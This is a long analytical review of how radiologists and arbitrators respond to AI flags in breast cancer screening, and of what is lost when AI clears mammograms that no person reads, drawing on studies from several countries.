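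All of this is inference, because neither study analysed arbitrators' decisions by when in a session they were made. The English screening software records the outcome of each arbitration. If it also records the time, researchers could check whether arbitrators dismiss more cases later in a session or after a long spell of ordinary reading.

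## When AI flags a cancer that people missed, does the final reviewer act on it?

An AI flag on a missed cancer helps the woman only if the final reviewer recalls her. Researchers who run AI on old mammograms have to guess how often that would happen, and their guess can determine whether AI appears to help.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* was a simulation on 275,900 cases from two countries. Where a case had not originally gone to arbitration, the simulation used the original second reader's opinion as the arbitrator's decision. If both original readers had cleared a woman, the simulated arbitrator cleared her too, even if the AI had flagged her, so the AI could never add a cancer that both readers had missed.

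Researchers in Western Australia simulated the arbitrator's decisions instead. In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), they replaced one radiologist with an AI system for 108,970 screens. The AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed on 20,120 screens that nobody had arbitrated. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with random recall decisions for these screens, varying how likely the arbitrator was to recall women with and without cancer.

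The screening programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. An arbitrator who recognised every disputed cancer would have raised this to 7.30, or about 36 more cancers in the whole group. An arbitrator who missed some of them could easily lose that gain. An arbitrator who recalled all the disputed cancers that the programme had found would also have to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers to be 95% sure of beating the programme's detection rate. One who recalled only 80% of the cancers the programme had found would have to recall at least 91% of the disputed interval cancers. The recall rate would exceed the programme's 3.38% if the arbitrator recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer whose screens were disputed.

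### What arbitrators did in London

In a study by Warren and colleagues, real arbitrators recalled only about a quarter of the interval cancers that reached them when AI was the second reader. The researchers used old mammograms from 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres, and kept 45,602 women after exclusions. Both arms of the study included the same women. The human arm used the opinions of the two original readers, while the AI arm replaced the second reader with Google's system. Each centre's usual rule for sending cases to arbitration led to 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

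Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers worked in pairs to arbitrate all 8,732 cases. Each pair looked at the current and earlier images before seeing the original readers' notes or the boxes the AI had drawn. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, so they prepared by watching a 10-minute video and reviewing 100 cases with the AI's decision and the true outcome. About 7% of the arbitrated cases were cancers, including those diagnosed over the following 39 months.

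In this table, a cancer counts as flagged if at least one of the two readers wanted to recall the woman.

| Cancers | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled after arbitration | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
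| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm, but afterwards it was ahead by only 9. The remaining difference of 1.2 percentage points in sensitivity could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The study met its main goal of showing that replacing the second reader with AI did not lower sensitivity or specificity by more than 5 percentage points. But Kelly and colleagues had calculated a larger gain for the same AI system by counting its flags before arbitration, and that gain had almost disappeared after arbitration.

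The first row of the table includes only the 352 cancers that the original service had recalled, so a new set of decisions could lower that number but not raise it. The new arbitrators dismissed 26 of these cancers in the human arm, but that doesn't mean they were worse than the original arbitrators.

The reverse is true of the cancers that appeared later. Human readers had flagged 51 of these at the time, but the service had either not recalled the women or recalled them and found nothing. The new arbitrators would have recalled 21 of the 51. So even without AI, whether a woman with a disputed cancer is recalled depends partly on who arbitrates.

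The AI arm required 142% more arbitrations at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% more at the other. Ordinary readings by people fell by 46%. They would have halved, but the AI could not process images from 8.7% of the women, for instance because of breast implants, so those women still needed two human readers.

Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm saved 36% of reading time at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 44% at the other, or 40% overall. They assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But under that assumption, their published counts give a saving of only about a third at each centre.

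### The 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The arbitrators decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged. The original service had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next screen. The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the 3,124 false AI flags (74%), sparing about 25 women an unnecessary recall for every cancer they dismissed.

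Recalling everyone in this group would therefore have been a poor policy. Only 93 of the 2,400 women (3.9%) had cancer, and tests at the time would not have found all of those cancers. About a fifth of the women the arbitrators did recall in the AI arm had cancer. A better reviewer would have recalled more of the 93 women with cancer without recalling many of the others.

The arbitrators seem to have been unable to do that. From the published results, we can compare how often they dismissed women whom at least one reader had flagged.

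| Women flagged by at least one reader | Dismissed in the human arm | Dismissed in the AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 7% | 7% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 59% | 75% |
| No cancer within the follow-up period | 60% | 73% |

In both arms, the arbitrators dismissed women with later cancers about as often as women who remained free of cancer. They recognised most of the cancers that the original service had found, but they could not distinguish the rest from false alarms. Because the same thing happened when both readers were human, distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. (The human arm had only 51 flagged later cancers, so the 59% is imprecise.)

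Distrust might still partly explain why the arbitrators dismissed more flagged women in the AI arm, both with and without cancer. But the AI arm also had more false flags, which may have been easier to reject.

### A correct flag in the wrong place

Many of the 93 flags gave the arbitrators no usable evidence of cancer. Experts who took no part in the arbitration marked where each cancer was, or where it later appeared. Warren and colleagues could compare these locations with the AI's boxes for 84 of the 93 women.

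| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| Only one of the woman's cancers | 4 |
| Only places without cancer | 36 |

The AI correctly flagged the 36 women in the last row as having cancer but marked the wrong location. For example, it might draw a box around a harmless calcium deposit in the left breast when the cancer is in the right. The arbitrator, who sees only that box, would inspect the deposit and correctly conclude that it is harmless, with nothing in the flag to direct them to the right breast.

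Some of these flags will occur by chance. The AI flagged 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers without detecting any sign of disease. It flagged about 105, so it did detect something in many of them. But while it flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, it marked the right place in only 16% of all interval cancers and 15% of all next-round cancers.

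Recalling a woman because of a box in the wrong place might not help her much either, because the doctors examining her would probably start with the marked spot and might find nothing. Warren and colleagues counted every recalled woman with cancer as a success, so their figures may overstate how many cancers arbitration would have led doctors to find.

The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in each of the other 48 women, so the arbitrators had a better chance of spotting these. But a correct mark doesn't prove that the cancer was recognisable at the time, because the experts who marked the cancers' locations knew where the disease had eventually appeared.

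Extra boxes may have distracted the arbitrators. A pair of arbitrators who had already rejected one harmless spot might have expected the next to be harmless too. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 boxes in places without cancer, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But that average is high partly because 36 of the 93 cases had every box in the wrong place, so it would have been above 0.52 even if extra boxes had no effect on the arbitrators.

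Earlier mammograms could also have led the arbitrators to dismiss cancers. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. The arbitrators reported that these images had changed their decision for 66% of the women who had them, only slightly more than the 60% for all AI-arm cases with earlier images. The paper's discussion section gives 71% instead of 66%.

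A spot that hasn't changed since earlier images is usually reassuring, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not looked at those images. But some cancers grow so slowly that they look much the same after three years. Ignoring the earlier images would be a poor remedy, because they also help reviewers reject false flags.

Of the 21 readers who completed a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and only five trusted it more than that. Twelve thought it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images were available. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 dismissed cancers and in 48% of the AI arm's arbitrations overall. But they gave these ratings while believing the flags were false, so the ratings don't show whether distrust caused the dismissals.

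### Did the Stockholm radiologists distrust the AI?

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed how real consensus meetings responded to flags from different readers, using the trial's results for 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer (PPV) | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
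| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 484 | 82.6% | 34% | 28.3 |

The meetings acted on AI-only flags much less often than on flags from one radiologist, but the women they did recall after AI-only flags were more than six times as likely to have cancer. This suggests that radiologists demanded stronger evidence before they believed the AI.

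But the same numbers could arise without any distrust, if reviewers recall every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 3%, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her. In an invented example, the AI flags 1,000 women, of whom 40 have a 25% chance of cancer and the rest have almost none. A radiologist also flags 1,000 women, of whom 140 have a 3.5% chance and the rest have almost none. Using the same threshold for both groups, the reviewers would recall 4% of the women flagged by the AI, with a PPV of 25%, and 14% of those flagged by the radiologist, with a PPV of 3.5%.

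According to AuntMinnie, Dembrower and colleagues similarly suggested that the signs in cases flagged by the AI may be less obvious to a radiologist. The best test of the meetings' decisions is how many cancers later appeared in the women whose cases they dismissed. If the meetings had recalled 14.2% of AI-only flags, they would have called back about 180 more women. Those extra recalls would have been as productive as recalls prompted by one radiologist if they had found about six more cancers. Dembrower and colleagues did not yet have the data on interval cancers when they published this analysis.

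The recall decisions for cases with two flags are harder to explain without some distrust of the AI. Reviewers at the meetings recalled 57% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged and the AI had passed, but only 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist. Yet cancer was very probably more common in the second group. Nine cancers were found among the 629 cases flagged by both radiologists, and 61 among the 632 flagged by the AI and one radiologist. For the rates to have been equal, about 52 of the 269 dismissed cases that both radiologists had flagged, or nearly one in five, would have to have been cancers.

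The radiologists therefore seem to have given too little weight to the AI's result, both when it flagged a case and when it did not. But they had reason to be careful with cases that two colleagues thought suspicious, because dismissing all 629 would have missed 9 cancers while avoiding 351 false alarms. Members of a consensus meeting may also find a colleague's suspicion easier to understand, since a colleague can explain it and an AI system can usually show only a mark or a score.

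Experiments in which radiologists combined their own judgement with AI predictions gave similar results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions did not improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of what they already knew, which overstates the value of agreement when both judgements are based on the same shadow.

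The French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues gives some support to the view that radiologists respond to the image itself. Hiding the source of a flag hardly changed how many correct AI flags the second readers dismissed. They also rejected 63% of false AI flags on large harmless calcifications and 46% of those on tiny ones, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A general distrust of AI would not produce that pattern. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the dismissed cancers may have been too subtle, that frequent false flags may have overloaded readers, or that some boxes were too large or too small to direct attention to the right place.

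Stockholm's results probably reflect both distrust of the AI and caution. The comparison of cases with two flags is the best evidence that radiologists undervalued the AI. But a low recall rate was reasonable for cases flagged only by the AI, because the meetings found cancer in only about 1 in 100 of them. The data do not show how far the rate was below what it should have been.

### When an AI flag does change a decision

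Final reviewers in Scotland's GEMINI study recalled 4.1% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, nearly the same share as in Stockholm. This review found cancer in 11 women. According to de Vries and colleagues, arbitrators had previously considered four of them and decided not to recall them, but the reviewers reversed that decision after the AI flagged their cases.

A second look at the case, rather than the AI flag, may have persuaded the reviewers. In London, new arbitrators recalled many women whom the original service had cleared, even in the human arm, so another look can be enough to find a cancer. GEMINI had no comparison group in which reviewers re-examined dismissed cases without an AI flag, so its results can't separate the two effects.

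Most of the Scottish reviews were quick. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the flags and recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. They recalled 17% of the women whose cases took one to two minutes. Reviewers spend longer on images that look suspicious, so this difference doesn't show that slower reviews would have found more cancers. Apart from seeing no change since earlier images, their most common reasons for dismissing a case were that the marked area looked benign (30%) or showed calcium in a blood vessel (7%).

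In PRAIM, the German "safety net" study, the radiologist who was about to pass a case was the first to respond to the AI's alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports what happened after these alerts.

| Step in the German study | Examinations |
|---|---|
| A radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
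| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| She had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Accepting an alert sent the woman's case to a consensus conference, which could still dismiss it, and only 24% of the alerts led to a recall. The 24% is fairer to compare with other services than the 48%, which is about ten times the share of AI-only flags that led to recall in Stockholm.

| Service | Who had passed the case before the AI review | AI flags or alerts leading to recall | Recalled women who had cancer | Flags or alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis |
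|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Two radiologists | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Scotland | The full routine process | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Hungary, live use | The full routine process | 4.0% | 23% | 0.9% |
| Germany | The radiologist who saw the alert | 24% | 38% | 9.1% |

The Hungarian figures come from the additional arbitrator whom Ng and colleagues studied. Cancer was about nine times as common among the German alerts, so Germany's higher recall rate doesn't necessarily mean that its radiologists trusted AI more. The German service recalled about 2.7 women for each cancer found through an alert, while the other three recalled between four and five.

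The other radiologist could have flagged some of the 204 cancers, so the German researchers go too far when they write that all of them would otherwise have been missed. The acceptance rate may also be unusually high, since radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it mainly for cases that it had labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest. Those who kept using it for suspicious cases may have been more willing to follow its advice.

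The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancer, but the researchers had not yet followed them long enough to find out. The 204 cancers show that an alert can correct a radiologist's mistake, but not what share of such mistakes alerts correct.

### A specialist's second look in the United States

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at 109 sites in four US states. A single radiologist read each examination using AI marks and a four-level rating of suspicion. If the AI score was high but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the case. If the specialist agreed with the AI, they discussed the case with the original radiologist, who made the final decision.

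The specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8.0%.

| | Before the AI programme | With the AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer (PPV) | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The paper's main text does not report how often the specialist agreed with the AI, or how often the radiologist then changed the decision. The programme recalled about 1,250 more women and found about 207 more cancers than it would have at the earlier rates. If the second look had produced all of these extra recalls and cancers, about 7.5% of the reviewed cases would have led to a recall and about 1.2% to a cancer diagnosis.

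The true contribution could be quite different, because radiologists also had the AI's marks during their first reading. Louis and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two effects. They also compared one period with a later one instead of randomising women. Most of them work for DeepHealth, which makes the system.

A later analysis suggests that the programme mainly helped radiologists who did not specialise in breast imaging. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, while specialists' rate did not change significantly. General radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%. An accompanying editorial questioned whether the specialist review was efficient.

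The radiologists knew that a specialist might review the cases they cleared, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected how many women they recalled. A radiologist might recall a borderline case so that a colleague wouldn't question the decision later. The prospect of review could therefore have increased both recalls and detected cancers without a specialist seeing those women's mammograms.

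## What is lost when no person sees the cases that AI passes?

A reviewer who sees only the AI's flags can dismiss false alarms, but can't find a cancer in a mammogram that never arrives. If the AI flags a share *s* of the cancers and the reviewer recalls a share *r* of those, then

sensitivity of flags-only review = *s* × *r*

Since *r* cannot be more than 1, the whole arrangement cannot be more sensitive than the AI alone. A better reviewer, or two of them, can only bring its sensitivity closer to the AI's.

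*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies in which AI working alone flagged 73% of cancers, with a specificity of 92%. At that sensitivity, the AI would pass 27 of every 100 cancers. A final reviewer who saw only the flagged cases could recall at most 73, and would recall 66 if they recognised nine in ten. If another person also read every mammogram and noticed a third of the cancers that the AI passed, 82 would reach the final reviewer, who would recall 74 at the same success rate.

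*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), a Danish study, allows a similar comparison on real mammograms. The researchers tested a commercial system on 257,671 examinations, with two years of follow-up. They set the AI first to match the average sensitivity of the first readers, and then to match their specificity, a stricter setting.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Recalled or flagged |
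|---|---|---|
| First human reader alone | 63.7% | 2.7% |
| AI alone, looser setting | 63.7% | 4.0% |
| AI alone, stricter setting | 58.6% | 2.7% |
| Two people, with arbitration | 73.9% | 2.7% |
| One person and AI, looser setting, with arbitration | 76.2% | 3.3% |
| One person and AI, stricter setting, with arbitration | 74.6% | 2.7% |

Without the human reading, even a perfect reviewer of the cases AI flagged would have found 12 to 16 fewer cancers in every 100. The gap could be wider, because the figures for AI alone do not subtract any cancers that a reviewer would dismiss. However, the last two rows depend on assumptions about what arbitrators would have done.

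### Raising the ceiling by flagging more

A service using flags-only review would probably choose a looser operating point than either of these, since its reviewer could dismiss the extra false alarms. American data give an idea of the downside. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran Transpara, the system used in MASAI, on 26,693 ordinary digital mammograms and 4,824 examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. Transpara sorted them into low, intermediate and elevated risk. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*.

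| Cases the reviewer would see | Share of examinations | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, elevated risk | 14.0% | 74.4% |
| Mammography, elevated or intermediate risk | 41.8% | 94.0% |
| Tomosynthesis, elevated risk | 12.1% | 78.4% |
| Tomosynthesis, elevated or intermediate risk | 31.9% | 89.2% |

For mammography, the reviewer would have to look at three times as many cases to raise the maximum share of cancers they could find from 74% to 94%. The other 6% would still be in low-risk examinations that nobody read. For tomosynthesis, 11% of the cancers would be in such examinations, although the percentages imply that this is only about 4 cancers out of 37.

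Chen and colleagues emphasise the negative predictive value, which is the share of women passed by the AI who did not have cancer. It was always at least 99.8%. But fewer than 1 in 100 of the women screened had cancer, so a system that passed everybody would have scored above 99%.

Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the cancers the AI missed were commonly small and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results in a programme that screens women every year. The yearly interval matters because a cancer missed in the United Kingdom may have three years to grow before the next screen.

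### When AI clears half the mammograms or more

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated three uses of a different AI system on 249,402 mammograms from the same Danish region. In two of them, the AI replaced one reader. In the third, the AI passed the mammograms with the lowest scores and recalled the women whose mammograms had the highest scores, and people read only the half with scores in between.

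| Role of the AI | Human readings saved | Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | Sensitivity compared with two people | Recall compared with two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.03 | | |
| First reader | 48.8% | 6.09 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Second reader | 48.7% | 5.91 | 1.58 points lower | 0.06 points lower |
| Triage, with no human reading of low or high scores | 49.7% | 6.14 | 1.33 points higher | Held equal by design |

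It may seem odd that detection was highest when people read the fewest mammograms. In all three simulations, the AI pathway lost some of the cancers that radiologists had originally found and gained some that had appeared between screens. With triage, the gains outweighed the losses. (Replacing the second reader did worst because the second readers in this region were the more experienced ones.)

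A final reviewer might not keep those gains. The simulation counted every cancer among the high-scoring women as detected, but the London arbitrators dismissed most of the interval cancers that reached them. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same mammograms on which they tested them, which can make an AI system look more accurate than it is. They consider triage the best of the three options, but Danish guidelines do not allow a service to replace both readers.

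A trial in Córdoba, Spain, applied two pathways to the examinations of 31,301 women as they came in for screening. In the standard pathway, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI pathway, Transpara classified about two thirds of the examinations as low risk, and these counted as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI pathway reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Both increases came from ordinary mammography, and neither rate changed significantly for tomosynthesis.

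ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI pathway missed 11 cancers and the pathway without AI missed 54. The difference of 43 is larger than the roughly 30 extra cancers implied by the detection rates, so the two counts may not cover exactly the same cancers. Ten of the 11 were noticed by only one of the two radiologists in the standard pathway, which suggests that they were hard to see.

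The researchers could identify those 11 cancers only because radiologists had also read the low-risk examinations. A service that stopped those readings would have sent the same women home without knowing it had missed anything. The 11 also exclude any cancer that both pathways passed. ScreenPoint Medical describes clearance without a human reader as investigational in its disclaimer, and neither the American nor the European approval of Transpara covers it.

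### Leaving a case to AI only when it is certain

An AI system can also estimate how uncertain its score is. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used this estimate to decide which mammograms people should read. The AI alone decided whether to recall a woman only when the uncertainty was low enough, and two radiologists read all the other mammograms. The score alone is a poor guide to certainty, because this kind of AI tends to be overconfident. The best measure of uncertainty they tried was entropy, which is highest when the average estimated probability of cancer in the most suspicious area is close to 50%.

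RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the test, which used 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht. The researchers set the thresholds on half of them and tested the strategy on the other half. The AI's assessment was classed as certain for 38% of the examinations, which reduced the radiologists' readings by the same share. With the hybrid strategy, recall was 23.6 per 1,000 and cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 with two radiologists.

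The AI would have confidently passed as normal only one cancer that the programme had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman, visible as calcifications. The first radiologist had scored her breast as normal, the second had been suspicious, and the arbitrator had recalled her. The strategy also caught at least two invasive cancers that the AI alone would have passed, because the AI's predictions for them were uncertain and the cases went to the radiologists.

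But one known loss is weak evidence of safety, because the whole collection contained only 34 interval cancers, about 17 in each half, so the test could hardly measure how the strategy affects them. Cancer was also more common in the examinations the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) than in the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), since the AI can be certain that a woman has cancer. The AI would make 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those recalls too. That would protect some women from false alarms, but it would not find a cancer that the AI had confidently passed.

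### How a missed cancer comes to light

To calculate its sensitivity, a service has to know how many cancers it missed. In ordinary double reading, each reader finds some of the cancers the other missed. If people see only the cases the AI flags, every cancer found at screening will be one the AI flagged. A service that counted only those cancers would calculate the AI's sensitivity as 100%, however many cancers the AI had passed.

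In Kelly and colleagues' NHS study of Google's system, its sensitivity fell from 91.3% to 54.1% once the count included cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months.

Interval cancers are the surest sign that screening is missing cancers, but collecting data on them takes years. MASAI's results on them appeared three years after the last women in the trial had their mammograms. Even then, somebody has to review the earlier images to judge whether a person could have found the cancer.

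The next round of screening may catch fewer missed cancers than it does now. At present, if two people overlook a cancer, different readers can find it in the next round. If the same AI decides again which images people see, it may pass a slow-growing cancer a second time. That cancer would then be found only when it caused symptoms, perhaps many years after the first miss.

A faster check is to have people read a random sample of the cases that the AI passed, but few of these contain cancer. Suppose an AI system passes 90,000 women in a year, and a radiologist could spot a cancer in 54 of them, or 0.6 per 1,000. A random sample of 5,000 would contain three such cancers on average, and would have a 5% chance of containing none.

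Statisticians can still put an upper limit on what such a sample might have missed. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, use a standard method that gives this limit with 99% confidence. If nobody finds a cancer among *n* randomly chosen women, the highest plausible rate is about 4.6 ÷ *n*. For 5,000 women that is 0.9 per 1,000, so there could still be up to about 83 cancers among the 90,000. Each woman must count only once, because four images of the same woman are not independent checks.

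Shafie and colleagues also trained an AI model to keep cancers away from the threshold below which it dismisses a case. When they required the model to keep 98% of cancers for human reading, it could dismiss only 20% of examinations in a Canadian collection and 14% in a larger international one. In California, Transpara rated far more mammograms, 58%, as low risk. The comparison is rough, because Shafie and colleagues tested a research model on collections with far more cancers than ordinary screening. But a service that insists on missing very few cancers may be able to leave fewer cases unread than it would expect from the headline figures.

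None of these studies tested a random audit in a working service. Sampling can't replace long-term follow-up, because the people who read the sample will miss some of the cancers that the AI missed.

### When the machines or the software change

An estimate of sensitivity can suddenly go out of date when equipment changes. In Grampian, the AI flagged 8% to 13% of women each month until the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines. It then flagged 24% to 39%, although nobody had changed the AI. The first human readers' recall rate stayed roughly within its usual range. The AI's developer had to supply separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade. De Vries and colleagues later paused all changes to the machines while they ran GEMINI.

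A jump like that is hard to overlook because the reviewers suddenly have two or three times as much work. If an upgrade lowered the scores instead, the reviewers would have less to do and more cancers would go unread. Something similar happened with the Philips machine in Switzerland, where the AI flagged few women and missed a third of the cancers. In a flags-only service, a fall in flags might be the only early warning, and people could easily mistake it for an improvement.

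Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in one group of women requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their live test at 12 London sites included 73 cancers over about two months.

New versions of the AI raise the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

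| Cancers given the highest score | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Both together | 78.1% | 83.0% |

With the update, a reviewer who sees only the highest-scoring cases could find more of the cancers that radiologists had already found without it, but no more of those they had missed. A service that tested the new version only on cancers found at screening would overestimate its benefit.

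The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, to put a named person in charge of monitoring who reports regularly to the clinical director. In a service where people read only the flagged cases, that person would also need human readings of some unflagged cases, since the flags alone give little information about what the AI has passed.

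### People miss cancers too

Supporters of automated clearance reply that radiologists also miss cancers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* cites Norwegian reviews in which radiologists looked back at earlier screens and classified 20–30% of screen-detected and interval cancers as missed. In Chen's data, radiologists who read every mammogram missed 11% of the cancers, while only 6% were in the examinations the AI rated low risk.

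A person reading the cases that AI passes would also miss some cancers, so the loss is only the cancers that person would have caught. If 6 of every 100 cancers are in those cases and a reader would have found half of them, the screening service misses 3 that it would otherwise have found. To make up for this, readers would have to find 3 more among the other 94.

Radiologists might find more cancers if they spent the time they saved on harder cases. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations about which the AI was uncertain. The extra time would therefore go to the cases where people most need help. But her study reused old readings, so it could not test whether radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find more cancers. De Vries and colleagues point out that their simulations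 also assume that readers' performance does not change with workload.

A service may be able to save time and still have a person look at every case. In one of the GEMINI simulations, a person read every mammogram, and the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the woman did not need a recall. This would have saved 37% of the readings without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine double reading had found. Verboom's strategy saved 38%, but no person read the cases in which the AI was certain. The studies used different AI systems and different women, so the similar savings are partly luck, but in Grampian most of the saving came while keeping a reader who could catch cancers in the cases the AI had passed.

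## Which changes to the final review have been shown to help?

A human reader on every mammogram can catch some of the cancers that the AI doesn't flag, but can't stop the final reviewer from dismissing a cancer that the AI did flag. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent such dismissals. Most of the evidence on them comes from students, professionals in other fields or calculations on old cases, and very little comes from arbitrators.

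A change can either lower the reviewer's decision threshold or help the reviewer tell cancers from false alarms. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* shows how hard the second is. Arbitrators recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer who reached them and dismissed 52.5% of the women without it. These rates put the two peaks in the first section's bell-curve model about 1.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.3 for first readers in the same study. Earlier readers had already cleared most of the easy cases, so the arbitrators were not necessarily less skilled.

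Lowering the threshold without making other changes can produce many false alarms for each extra cancer found. In London, the AI flags that reviewers dismissed included about 25 false alarms for each cancer.

### Inserting known cancers

If reviewers miss cancers because cancers are rare, a service could make cancers seem more common by adding old cases with a known diagnosis. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes two laboratory tests of this idea, mostly on undergraduates. Participants searched noisy grey images for a letter T in the first experiment and for a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour in the second. The target appeared in 4% of images.

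Under the standard arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian screening. Under the new arrangement, only one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. Participants got feedback on the extra images and knew why these images had been added. The additions raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

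The researchers reported their results as the odds that each measure was higher under the new arrangement. These odds measure how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is.

| Measure | Letters | Tumour-like discs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False alarms | 6 to 1 | More than 1,000 to 1 |
| Ability to tell targets from other things | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

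With the discs, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants were no better at telling targets from the background. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

The new arrangement also changed the final review. If one reviewer rejected a flagged image, a second reviewer looked at it and could accept it. This second review may account for some of the added hits and false alarms. Only the first searchers received the inserted targets, so the experiments don't show what would happen if arbitrators received them.

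A final reviewer might need many inserted cases. If 1 in 100 flagged cases is cancer, a service would have to add 10 known cancers to every 100 flagged cases to raise the share of cancers to 10%, and 77 to reach the 44% in the experiments.

### Short bursts of practice

A service could group known cases into short practice sessions with feedback instead of spreading them through the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for threats in 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained one. Ten blocks of 40 practice images with feedback interrupted the task, and half of the practice images contained a threat.

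With the bursts, participants did not miss a larger share of the rare threats than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell threats from harmless objects stayed about the same.

Two later studies were more encouraging. One tested cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical screening, and the other tested newly trained airport screeners. In both, a burst lowered the threshold and also improved discrimination. The cytologists are the closest of these groups to radiologists, but none of the three studies used mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that bursts improve discrimination only in tasks where rarity had reduced it. Mammography could be one of those tasks, because the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues discriminated better in the laboratory than in the clinic.

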